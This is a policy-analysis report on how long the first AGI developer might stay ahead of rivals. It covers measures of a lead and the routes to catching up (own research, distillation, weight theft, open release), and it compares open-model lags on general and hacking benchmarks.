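# How long the first developer of AGI would stay ahead, and what that means for takeoff and oversight

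## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as skilled people. Several companies are trying to build it. If one succeeds, it will be the only developer with AGI until a second has it too. How long would that period last, and what would depend on its length?

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, sets out two opposed views. In the first, AGI spreads as earlier technologies did. Rivals invest, imitate and move resources until the early lead wears away, and only the speed of the process is uncertain. In the second, the leader turns its head start into a permanent advantage. Sytsma focuses on economic dominance and assumes that developers can deploy AGI reliably and keep it under control. Without that assumption, the length of the lead also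 matters because it limits how long the leader can test, hold back or repair a system before a rival moves ahead.

### What goes into a frontier model

The frontier is the highest capability that any developer has reached by a given date, and a frontier model is one at or close to it. Today's frontier models are neural networks. During training, computers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the network performs well on its training data. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Cottier (2022), in *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models*, puts their size at about 350 gigabytes, which would fit on a portable hard drive, though holding them in working memory would have taken at least five of the best AI chips then on sale.

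Cottier counts four inputs to such a model: compute, data, algorithmic insights and talent. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that a developer uses. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, divides compute between serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. All three use the same chips, so more compute for one leaves less for the others.

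Compute also accounts for most of the spending. Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimates that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars each and that five to ten American firms produce them. A one-gigawatt data centre costs close to forty billion dollars, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on whether countries can build their own frontier AI. Even a well-funded developer needs years to install power and cooling, and few people have the research skills.

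Algorithmic improvements are harder to count. Some spread to every developer, and others stay with the firm that found them. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that methods specific to one developer can change the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to 61. Two firms with identical data centres can therefore produce models with very different capabilities.

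### AGI and takeoff

Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, defines AGI as AI that could readily perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the changes needed for AI to do the tasks, and could make those changes within a year if they prioritised them. Many narrower systems working together would also qualify as AGI.

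Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. The idea rests on a feedback loop: AI models can do AI research, so a better model speeds up work on its successor. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, distinguishes the speed of takeoff from timelines, which concern when advanced AI arrives. In CeSIA's terms, a slow takeoff takes months or years and a fast one takes days or hours.

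Writers start and end takeoff at different points, which causes a good deal of confusion. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* starts it at the "Automated Coder", the point at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI, and ends it when AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom starts it at human-level AI and ends it at superintelligence. Davidson starts it when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and ends it at 100 percent. Davidson's takeoff therefore ends at about the point where Bostrom's begins, so the length of one can't be inferred from the length of the other. The first developer's time alone with AGI falls within Bostrom's period.

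### Four measures of one lead

A developer can be "a year ahead" in several senses. Gan separates the capability gap, the calendar lag and the catch-up time. The opening question is about a fourth measure, replication time.

This example uses two invented developers, Aster and Birch, and a 100-point ability scale on which 70 points means AGI. Aster is the originator (or leader), the developer that reaches each level first. Birch is the follower (or rival).

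| Date | Aster | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2030 | 50 | below 50 |
| 1 January 2031 | 70 (AGI) | 50 |
| 1 November 2031 | 90 | 70 (AGI) |

On 1 January 2031, the day Aster first has AGI, the four measures come out as follows.

| Measure | What it asks | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | How far apart are the two on the scale today? | 20 points |
| Calendar lag | How long ago was Aster where Birch is now? | 12 months |
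| Replication time | How long from Aster's first having AGI to Birch's having it? | 10 months |
| Catch-up time | How long would Birch need to draw level if Aster stopped today? | about 18 months |

Birch takes longer to reach 70 points if Aster stands still, because part of Birch's progress comes from learning what Aster has already done. Suppose that Birch gains half a point a month from its own research, plus 7.5 percent of the gap from this learning. When the gap is 20 points, the learning adds 1.5 points a month, so Birch gains two points a month in total. As long as Aster also gains two points a month, the gap stays at 20 and Birch reaches AGI in ten months. If Aster stops, the gap narrows and Birch has less to learn. At 60 points, Birch gains only 0.75 points a month from learning, and it does not reach 70 until the middle of July 2032. Gan derives a general formula for this effect.

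A follower can also catch up with a halted leader in less time than its calendar lag. In Gan's model, this happens when the follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it, because the follower's compute keeps growing after the leader halts. For the United States and China, the AI Futures Project gives one figure for the "raw capabilities lead" and a separate, longer one for the time China would need to catch up if American development halted.

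Calendar lag and replication time are easy to confuse because they are closely related. The 12 months in the table are the replication time of the 50-point system, which Aster had in January 2030 and Birch has only now matched. The replication time of AGI is ten months, which nobody could observe before November 2031. Any lag measured today is the replication time of an older system, so using it to forecast AGI's replication time assumes that the next interval will resemble the last.

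Points also don't convert into months at a fixed rate. Aster is 20 points ahead in both January and November 2031, but the calendar lag shrinks from twelve months to ten because Aster covered its latest 20 points faster than the 20 before them. Progress accelerates much more in Gan's model, where the second half of the capability index takes a fifth as long as the first. With acceleration that strong, a follower could be only weeks behind and still face a system far more capable than its own.

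In November 2031 Birch has replicated AGI but has not caught up with Aster, which is at 90 by then. The replication time for AGI can therefore be short even when the gap is large on the day the rival reaches AGI.

### What counts as the same system

A rival might match the originator's capability, repeat its method, or obtain its weights. These are different achievements and can happen many months apart, as GPT-3 shows. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, the main report of Cottier's project, counts a model as a replication only if the rival trains it from scratch with an identical architecture and it scores within 2 percent of the original on the same benchmarks. By that standard, the first replication of GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, 23 months after GPT-3's publication. But DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months, though it had not set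 out to copy GPT-3.

Seven months is the relevant figure for the question of leads, because what a rival can do with a system depends on the system's abilities and hardly at all on whether its design is a copy. Replication time therefore runs until a rival has equal capability by any route, including inventing its own methods or stealing the weights. The route still affects what happens afterwards, because a thief who gets the weights has that one model but lacks the staff and methods to build the next.

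"Equal" leaves some room for judgement. Cottier concedes that the 2 percent threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and two models with the same benchmark scores may perform differently in practice. The number of copies a developer can run also matters. Davidson distinguishes between AI that is good enough to perform a task and AI that can run in enough copies to replace everyone who performs it. A rival with an equal model and a tenth of the chips has replicated the system by the definition used here, but it can put only about a tenth as many artificial workers on its research.

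### When the clock starts and stops

A developer has a model for some time before the public sees it. An observer can measure the originator's lead from when it finishes the model internally or from when it releases the model, and can end the measurement when the rival finishes its own model or when the rival releases it.

GPT-3's measured lead over Gopher depends on this choice. The seven months run from OpenAI's publication of the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 to DeepMind's completion of Gopher that December. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI published its paper four months later than it could have, and that DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine months, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. On those estimates, at least 11 months passed between the completion of the two models, and at least 16 between their publications, more than twice the original seven.

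The lead in AGI should be measured from when the first developer finishes training its model to when a rival finishes training its own. The first developer can use its model for research as soon as training ends, so its advantage begins before any release. Its monopoly ends when a rival has AGI too, even if the rival keeps its model secret. However, outsiders mostly see releases, and the gap between release dates equals the gap between completion dates only if both firms wait equally long before releasing. A leader that kept AGI for internal use would not meet that condition.

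### Who the rival is

The answer also depends on who has to catch up. The nearest rival may be another firm in the same country. In 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* placed new models from two US firms, SpaceXAI and Meta, behind the leading ones from two others, OpenAI and Anthropic. Such firms compete for customers under one government, which could impose the same rule on all of them. A companion paper by Gan, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), models several labs that race unless a common rule slows them all.

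No domestic rule binds a foreign firm or state. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes the United States and its allies as competing with the Chinese Communist Party, though Anthropic itself competes with Chinese developers and has a stake in how governments see that contest. A state can also continue development when a company would run out of investors. *Sovereign by necessity?* argues that a determined state can always build last year's model, which is useful but by definition behind what its adversaries may have.

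Another group, far larger than the developers, is everyone who can run a model whose weights have been released openly. Cottier was 85 percent confident that, in the two years after GPT-3, only machine-learning companies with more than ten million dollars, some of them working with universities or state bodies, had built publicly known models of its kind. Once Meta and others released the weights of their models, hundreds to thousands of people could run one independently. For these users, replication time is the wait until somebody releases an equally capable model. They can do little to shorten that wait, and few of them could build the model's successor. In the extreme case, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* treats as the ideal form of open source, every lab publishes its findings immediately, so all labs work from the same frontier and none has a lead.

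If takeoff lasts much longer than replication time, rivals will have their own AGI while the originator's systems are still fairly close to human level. If takeoff is shorter than replication time, the originator could be far beyond AGI before anyone else has it. Oversight means the testing, monitoring, review and regulation that should catch or prevent dangerous behaviour in an AI system. It takes time, and a leader that stops for longer than its rivals need to catch up loses its lead. A pause that binds only the leader would then mainly change who is in front. Anthropic concedes this in a passage quoted by Lawfare, a legal and policy outlet.

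## How rivals come to have the same system

A rival can match the originator by doing its own research, learning from papers and from people who change jobs, studying a product the originator sells, stealing the model weights, or downloading them if the originator releases them. Most followers combine several of these routes. The times in the table are rough judgements based on a few cases.

| Route | What the rival needs | Slowest step | Rough time | What the originator can withhold |
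|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own research | Chips, power, data, researchers | Building data centres or, if it has them, experiments | Years; under a year for a well-equipped rival already close behind | Its own methods, but not the chance to find others |
| Papers and staff | The same, with fewer experiments | Working out the details that nobody published | Months after the idea gets out | Papers, but not what former staff remember |
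| Released product | Access to it, a good model of its own, chips for training | Its own further training | Months after release | The product itself, or the reasoning behind its answers |
| Theft of the weights | A way in, and chips to run the model | Getting in | Days once inside; unknown before that | Access to the weights |
| Open release | Chips to run the model | Setting it up | Hours or days | Everything until release; afterwards only data and methods |

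### Own research and the role of compute

Building data centres takes years, but a developer that already has the chips can be much quicker. DeepMind was quick with Gopher because it could use the chips of its parent company, Google. A developer first runs experiments to learn what is worth building, then does a final training run. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, reports that labs use most of their compute for the experiments, and assumes that the final run takes about three months. Even a rival that knew exactly how to train the system would have to wait for that run to finish.

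The best evidence on whether good methods can make up for a shortage of chips comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* Three researchers at MIT collected data on 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. For each they had a score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and an estimate of the training compute. They then fitted this equation:

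$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} C_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the score of model $i$, corrected for lucky guesses. $C_i$ is its training compute, which the researchers take as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training data. $\delta_t$ stands for the period in which the model came out, $\nu_j$ for its developer, and $\varepsilon_i$ for anything specific to that model.

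The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Ten times as much compute raises it by 0.79. Release in the last of the study's three periods (July 2024 to March 2025) rather than the first (October 2022 to September 2023) raises it by 0.69. A model from the first period therefore needed $10^{0.69/0.79} \approx 7.5$ times as much compute as one from the last to get the same score. The researchers attribute this gain in efficiency to algorithms that all developers shared.

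The same conversion gives the differences between developers, with small developers as the baseline. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, gets as much out of its compute as a small developer would get out of 2.3 times the amount. For Microsoft the factor is 60.5, and the highest is about 61. The 61-fold figure compares the most efficient developer with small developers, not frontier labs with each other. OpenAI's estimated advantage is about ten times, but the standard error of its coefficient is nearly as large as the coefficient, so the data can't rule out that OpenAI has no advantage. Models from the same large developer can also differ a great deal, with those at the 90th percentile of efficiency getting 41 times as much from their compute as those at the 10th.

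These differences matter much less at the frontier, because compute has grown so much. Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top model of the first period, scored 30 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top model of the last period, scored 85 percent and used about 5,000 times as much compute. The score rose by 2.5 on the log-odds scale. The extra compute added 2.9, more than the whole rise. Shared progress added 0.7 and the change of developer added 0.3, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards, which subtracted 1.3. The researchers conclude that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, and that no firm or country is likely to stay in front without superior access to it.

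That conclusion should be treated with caution for two reasons. First, OpenAI and its closed competitors don't publish their training compute, so the study relies on one website's estimates for them, although compute remained the largest factor when the researchers left those models out. Second, the study excludes reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a problem step by step before answering. When the researchers added ten of them, frontier progress depended less on training compute, though it was still the largest factor. Reasoning models have since become the norm at the frontier, so the 80 to 90 percent figure describes an earlier period.

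The equation implies that if the leader's model scores 80 percent, a rival with a tenth of the compute and equally good methods should score about 65. The rival can wait for better methods to reach everyone. Shared methods cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold over the roughly 20 months between the first and last periods. At that rate, the saving would reach tenfold in just under two years, and the rival could then score 80 percent with its original compute, though the leader would have moved on by then. Two years is only an illustration, because the estimates place all of the shared gain between the first and second periods and none between the second and third.

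The rival could also make up for its shortage of compute by inventing more efficient methods. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 took about a tenth of the training compute of o1, the OpenAI model that it followed, if Epoch AI's estimate for o1 is right. But Epoch AI doubts that poorer labs can out-invent richer ones for long. Experiments need compute, and some improvements save more at larger scale. Scaling laws, modern language models and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.AI) combined, and Epoch AI thinks efficiency probably can't make up for a gap of that size.

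### Papers, staff and the knowledge that something works

A rival that hears of the leader's discovery can skip part of the search. Suppose the rival has ten ideas for a better model, only one of them works, and each takes two months to test. If it tests them in random order, it will need 5.5 tests on average to find the right one, or eleven months. If the leader's announcement rules out seven of the ten, the average falls to two tests, or four months.

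The announcement helps a rival lab even if it rules out none of the ten ideas. Before it, nobody knows whether any of them will work, and a sensible manager might stop after the fourth failure. Afterwards, the lab knows a solution exists and can justify putting all its people on finding it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon ran after the first one did.

In biology, for example, a small academic team achieved most of the accuracy of DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins far better than earlier programs. The team worked from the outline of AlphaFold 2's design, without knowing the exact architecture or the training methods. Within seven months it had built RoseTTAFold, which scored 80.3 percent on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2. The team still hadn't matched AlphaFold 2 when DeepMind published the details.

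Reasoning models spread faster, and several labs had their own within months of o1. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic needed only about two weeks from the announcement to develop one. Even if that's true, two weeks understates OpenAI's lead, since OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

Researchers who change employers take with them details that papers leave out, including which approaches failed. But researchers move to the leading developer as well as away from it. Epoch AI puts the pay of a junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic at about $350,000 a year, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. The first developer can stop publishing and pay people to stay, but anyone who does leave will still know which approach worked.

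None of this removes the need for experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on them than on final training runs, which would make little sense if they could just copy the leaders' methods. The MIT researchers also infer that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume, because part of each developer's efficiency comes from private knowledge. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues instead that AI spreads too fast for any lead to last, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. These views can both be right, because a rival can match the leader's performance by using its own methods or the leader's answers, without learning how the leader did it.

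### Learning from a released product

Anyone who can use a model can collect its answers and train another model on them. Most people now call this distillation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that in the original technique, the student model learned to match the teacher's whole probability distribution, which holds more information than the answer alone.

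Developers routinely distil their own models. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) gave the example of Google, which distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions. The dispute is over developers who distil a competitor's model in breach of its terms of use.

A model is trained in stages, and answers from the leader's model can help in each. First the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text (pre-training). Then it imitates good solutions to problems (supervised fine-tuning). Finally it attempts problems itself and is rewarded when it succeeds (reinforcement learning). *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists uses for a stronger model at every stage: it can write training data, supply worked reasoning, filter out errors and grade the weaker model's attempts.

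In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks almost all the benefit of distillation comes from the imitation stage. He considers the strongest models too expensive to use as graders and the gain from doing so small. The imitation data gives the student model a start in a new field, but the rival then has to do the long work of filtering, polishing and reinforcement learning itself.

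A rival can start collecting a model's answers at once, but distillation still takes months because of the work that comes afterwards. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours, according to CNAS. The rival also needs a good model of its own to start from and enough compute to train it further.

The originator has more control over distillation than over papers or staff. Many American developers already hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, because it makes the best training data. They can also look for suspicious customers, or sell the strongest model only to customers they trust. Rivals can't distil a model until its developer releases it, so any time the developer spends using it privately adds to the months that distillation takes.

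### How much distillation contributes

On 8 September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published the most detailed official accusation of distillation so far, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies write that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. They say it makes development significantly faster and cheaper, but their executive summary doesn't give a figure for either.

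The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the American models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and another model, V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than six months after R1, so the list as written can't explain how DeepSeek built the original R1. The agencies may have had later versions of R1 and V3 in mind.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) translates the ministry's statement, which calls the accusations baseless and describes distillation as a common practice that American firms use too. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report Broadband Breakfast carried. Moonshot declined to comment to AFP, The Straits Times reported.

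Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, had made a more specific accusation, that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable to build Kimi K3. Moonshot denied this in July, according to Antena 3's *Ce este „Kimi K3”, noul model chinez de inteligență artificială*, a Romanian version of a CNN report. On some benchmarks, K3 came behind only the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, a Russian news report, adds that Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers.

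Other researchers pointed to a lack of evidence, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). Lambert agrees that Chinese models call themselves Claude because their developers trained them on Claude's answers, but thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to have affected K3. The agencies' advisory contradicts this by listing "significant" Fable 5 data among K3's sources. The agencies may have evidence that they can't publish. Greenblatt's finding can't settle the matter because it doesn't show which version of Claude the text came from or how much that text improved K3.

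Controlled experiments exist only on a small scale. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained an open model with three billion weights on questions paired with either bare answers or a frontier model's worked reasoning. On school-level word problems, the model scored 3 percent after training on bare answers and between 52 and 55 percent after training on worked reasoning. On MATH, a harder test, it scored 11 percent with bare answers and between 12 and 16 percent with worked reasoning. The model had scored below 1 percent on the word problems before this training, so some of its large gain there may come from learning how to set out an answer. Neither result is much of a guide to a model hundreds of times larger.

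Epoch AI reviewed larger cases and found the same unevenness. Distilling R1 into smaller models reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on a graduate-level science test, and a hundredfold or more on MATH. Epoch AI's weak guess is that the saving across a broad range of abilities is several-fold. If it is fourfold, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would in effect be behind by a factor of 2.5 instead of 10. By the MIT equation, the rival would then score about 75 percent instead of 65 when the leader scores 80. The MIT figures may already include some of this gain, because the researchers count a developer's use of a teacher model as part of its own technology.

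Measuring the effect of distillation directly would require training the same frontier model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS says this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that no outside analyst has the model or the data. Comparing the models' strengths doesn't isolate the effect either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding and science than in abstract puzzles. Distillation would explain this if coding and science are easier to extract, but firms' focus on the skills customers pay for would explain it equally well.

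CNAS argues instead from the firms' behaviour, saying that doing so much distillation would be a remarkable mistake if it weren't worthwhile. That is fair, but it shows only that the data is worth more than its low price. A researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that itself distils other models, makes this case in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026). American labs pay human experts billions of dollars to write out solutions, and Chinese labs get similar material from American models for far less. If they lost access to those models, the Chinese labs could hire experts in China. DeepSeek also showed with an early version of R1 that a model can learn to reason from reinforcement learning alone, though less efficiently. CNAS replies that China's industry for expert data is underdeveloped, which suggests that Chinese developers do depend on distillation.

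Most of this evidence suggests that distillation makes a follower's progress cheaper and somewhat faster. Much less of it suggests that followers would stop progressing without it. According to a White House memorandum of April 2026, distilled models don't reproduce the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this is no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. A model that surpasses its teacher must have got some of its ability elsewhere, and for reasoning models the obvious source is the developer's own reinforcement learning.

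### Theft and open release

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model without training anything. The thief needs either a way into the developer's systems or an accomplice inside, as well as the code that runs the model and suitable chips. Copying even a large model is quick. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights. At two bytes each, as in GPT-3, they would take up 5.6 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in about half a day.

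Breaking into a developer's systems should take far longer than copying the weights. According to CNAS, American companies have invested heavily in computer security and in programmes against disloyal staff, but distillation gets around these defences because it doesn't require the weights. Nobody knows how long a determined state would need to defeat the defences. The developer might not notice the theft, and would then think it was still the only one with the system.

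There is little public evidence about theft. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that American prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Those secrets concerned Google's chips and data-centre software, not a model's weights. The case shows that an insider can get valuable technology out of a leading firm, but it doesn't help estimate how long stealing a frontier model would take.

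When a developer releases a model's weights openly, anyone can get them legally. A rival then needs only chips and a few hours or days to download the model and set it up. Moonshot presented K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the full weights for 27 July, so anyone who wanted their own copy would have to wait eleven days. The developer can't recall the weights once they are out, though it can still withhold its training data and methods.

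Leading developers seldom release their best models openly. By Epoch AI's measure, open models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Alibaba releases most of its models openly but keeps the strongest closed. Open release therefore mainly spreads abilities that a follower already has. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, used answers from Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 in training its own model, Inkling. If Moonshot did distil Claude, some of Claude's abilities may have reached Inkling through Kimi K2.5.

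### Copying AGI and running it

If the first developer kept AGI for its own use, rivals could not distill it or get it through an open release. They would have to rely on their own research, on staff who left the developer, and on theft. As long as the developer could keep AGI secret, rivals would also lack the encouragement of knowing it was possible.

A rival that stole the weights would have AGI as soon as its first copy ran. It would not need the training compute that decides who reaches the frontier, but its chips would still limit how many copies it could run. Suppose one copy of AGI occupies 16 chips. An originator with 800,000 chips could run 50,000 copies, and a thief with 40,000 chips could run 2,500. That would still be a large staff of tireless researchers, but to match the originator the thief would need twenty times as many chips. It would then have to build data centres, which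 is also the slowest step in doing its own research.

Moonshot ran into this limit with its own model, K3. A few days after the launch, it stopped accepting new users because it didn't have enough compute to serve them, The Insider reports.

A thief could try to get around the shortage by distilling the stolen model into a smaller one, using the model's full output probabilities, which ordinary customers don't see. DeepSeek's R1 gives an idea of how much capability would be lost. R1 uses 37 billion weights at each step. In Epoch AI's comparison, a distilled version with 7 billion weights scored 92.8 percent on MATH, against R1's 97.3. The gap was wider on the graduate-level science test, where the distilled version scored 49.1 percent and R1 scored 71.5. A thief who shrank AGI by a similar factor could run several times as many copies, but the copies might not be capable enough to count as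 AGI.

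## How far behind followers have been so far

Researchers can only measure how long followers took to match existing models. Most compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones, because outsiders can test both and know when each came out. For 2026, these comparisons mostly show lags of two to ten months, and much of that spread comes from the choice of test and the rule for calling two models equal.

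### How to compute a lag

Each of these figures is a calendar lag, meaning the time since a leading model first scored at least as high as the follower on the same test.

Epoch AI measures how far behind followers are with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 is a convenient example of a follower.

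| Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | 153.72 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 |

Until 17 November 2025, the best score was GPT-5's 150. Gemini 3 Pro then scored above 151.60, the score Kimi K2.6 got when it came out 153 days later. That puts Kimi K2.6's lag on release at five months, though no leading model ever scored exactly 151.60. Kimi K2.6 was better than GPT-5, which was more than eight months old by then, and worse than Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months old.

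The scores also contain random error, so a follower that is a fraction of a point short may be level. To allow for this, Epoch AI draws many random samples from its benchmark results and recalculates the index for each one. If the follower beats an older frontier model in at least 5 percent of the samples, Epoch AI counts the two as level and measures the lag from the last day that the older model was the best available. If Kimi K2.6 was level with Gemini 3 Pro by this test, its lag runs from December, when GPT-5.2 overtook Gemini 3 Pro, and falls from 153 days to about 130.

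This allowance can make a large difference. Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, scored 128.05 on an earlier version of the index, against 130.00 for the leader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI rated the two as equal, so for some weeks open models had no lag. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) makes no such allowance and uses a different index, from Artificial Analysis. It puts the same Llama model 71 days behind. OpenAI had released GPT-4o exactly 71 days before Llama, and GPT-4o led Llama by less than half a point on Epoch AI's index.

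The measured lag also depends on the day of measurement, because it grows by one day every day until the follower releases something better. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, when the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December, as Raschka notes, it was 93 days behind, though neither it nor the older model it had matched had changed. Averages over release days are therefore lower than averages over all days.

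### The main measurements

Besides Epoch AI and Raschka, several groups have measured the lag in different ways. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser and a campaigner for open models. Mozilla used data from METR, a research organisation that rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert.

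Computer hacking has had the most attention, because governments want to know when anyone will be able to download a dangerous ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's separate index for hacking. Lyptus Research applied METR's approach to 291 hacking tasks, according to the news site The Decoder. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a very different test, in which models look at photos of half-built IKEA furniture and reason about its assembly.

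| What the test covers | Period | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| General ability (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | Mid-2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | Mid-2026 | 8 to 10 months |
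| Hacking (AISI) | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Length of hacking tasks (Lyptus, in The Decoder) | Early 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Hacking (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |

Epoch AI's two general figures, about three months and then four, are weak evidence that the gap widened slightly. The 90 percent interval around the earlier figure runs from 1.1 to 5.3 months, which includes four. Epoch AI also changed its method. The earlier figure averages how long open models took to match each score level. The later one averages over days, so it includes the waiting time between open releases. When Epoch AI dropped the 5 percent rule and required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the 2026 figure rose from four months to six.

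AISI tested two open models, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, on 70 short tasks and a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The short tasks ranged from exercises for technically minded beginners to problems for people with ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each task. On these, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. The simulated attack has 32 steps, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not even been at the frontier for hacking.

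AISI regards the network attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan. The cause matters little for this report's question, since a system that can't sustain long work is not AGI in either case.

For public and private benchmarks, each lag is the time between a closed model first passing a given score, usually a multiple of five percent, and an open model passing it. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed the same ones 130 days later. The two ranges in the table come from about 110 of these crossings on 17 benchmarks.

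### Why the results differ

The lag is almost twice as long on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret, as on public ones. With a public benchmark, a developer may train its model on the questions by accident, train it on similar questions, or keep whichever version scores best. Epoch AI suspects that open developers tune their models to public tests more aggressively than closed ones do, which would make its own four-month figure too low.

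The private figure may be too high, though. Testers who want to keep questions secret often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, and a faulty set-up there can lower a model's score. OpenAI also had access to questions from FrontierMath, a private set of hard mathematics problems. Any advantage from that would make closed models seem to have reached a given score earlier than they really did.

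Even within a single subject, the lag depends heavily on the skill. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August 2026, scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent, so the follower had no lag on that test. But on ExploitBench, which tests turning a flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent. With six hours for another set of such attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 and Mythos 5 completed 247. These are Z.ai's own results, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes the same split between finding flaws and exploiting them.

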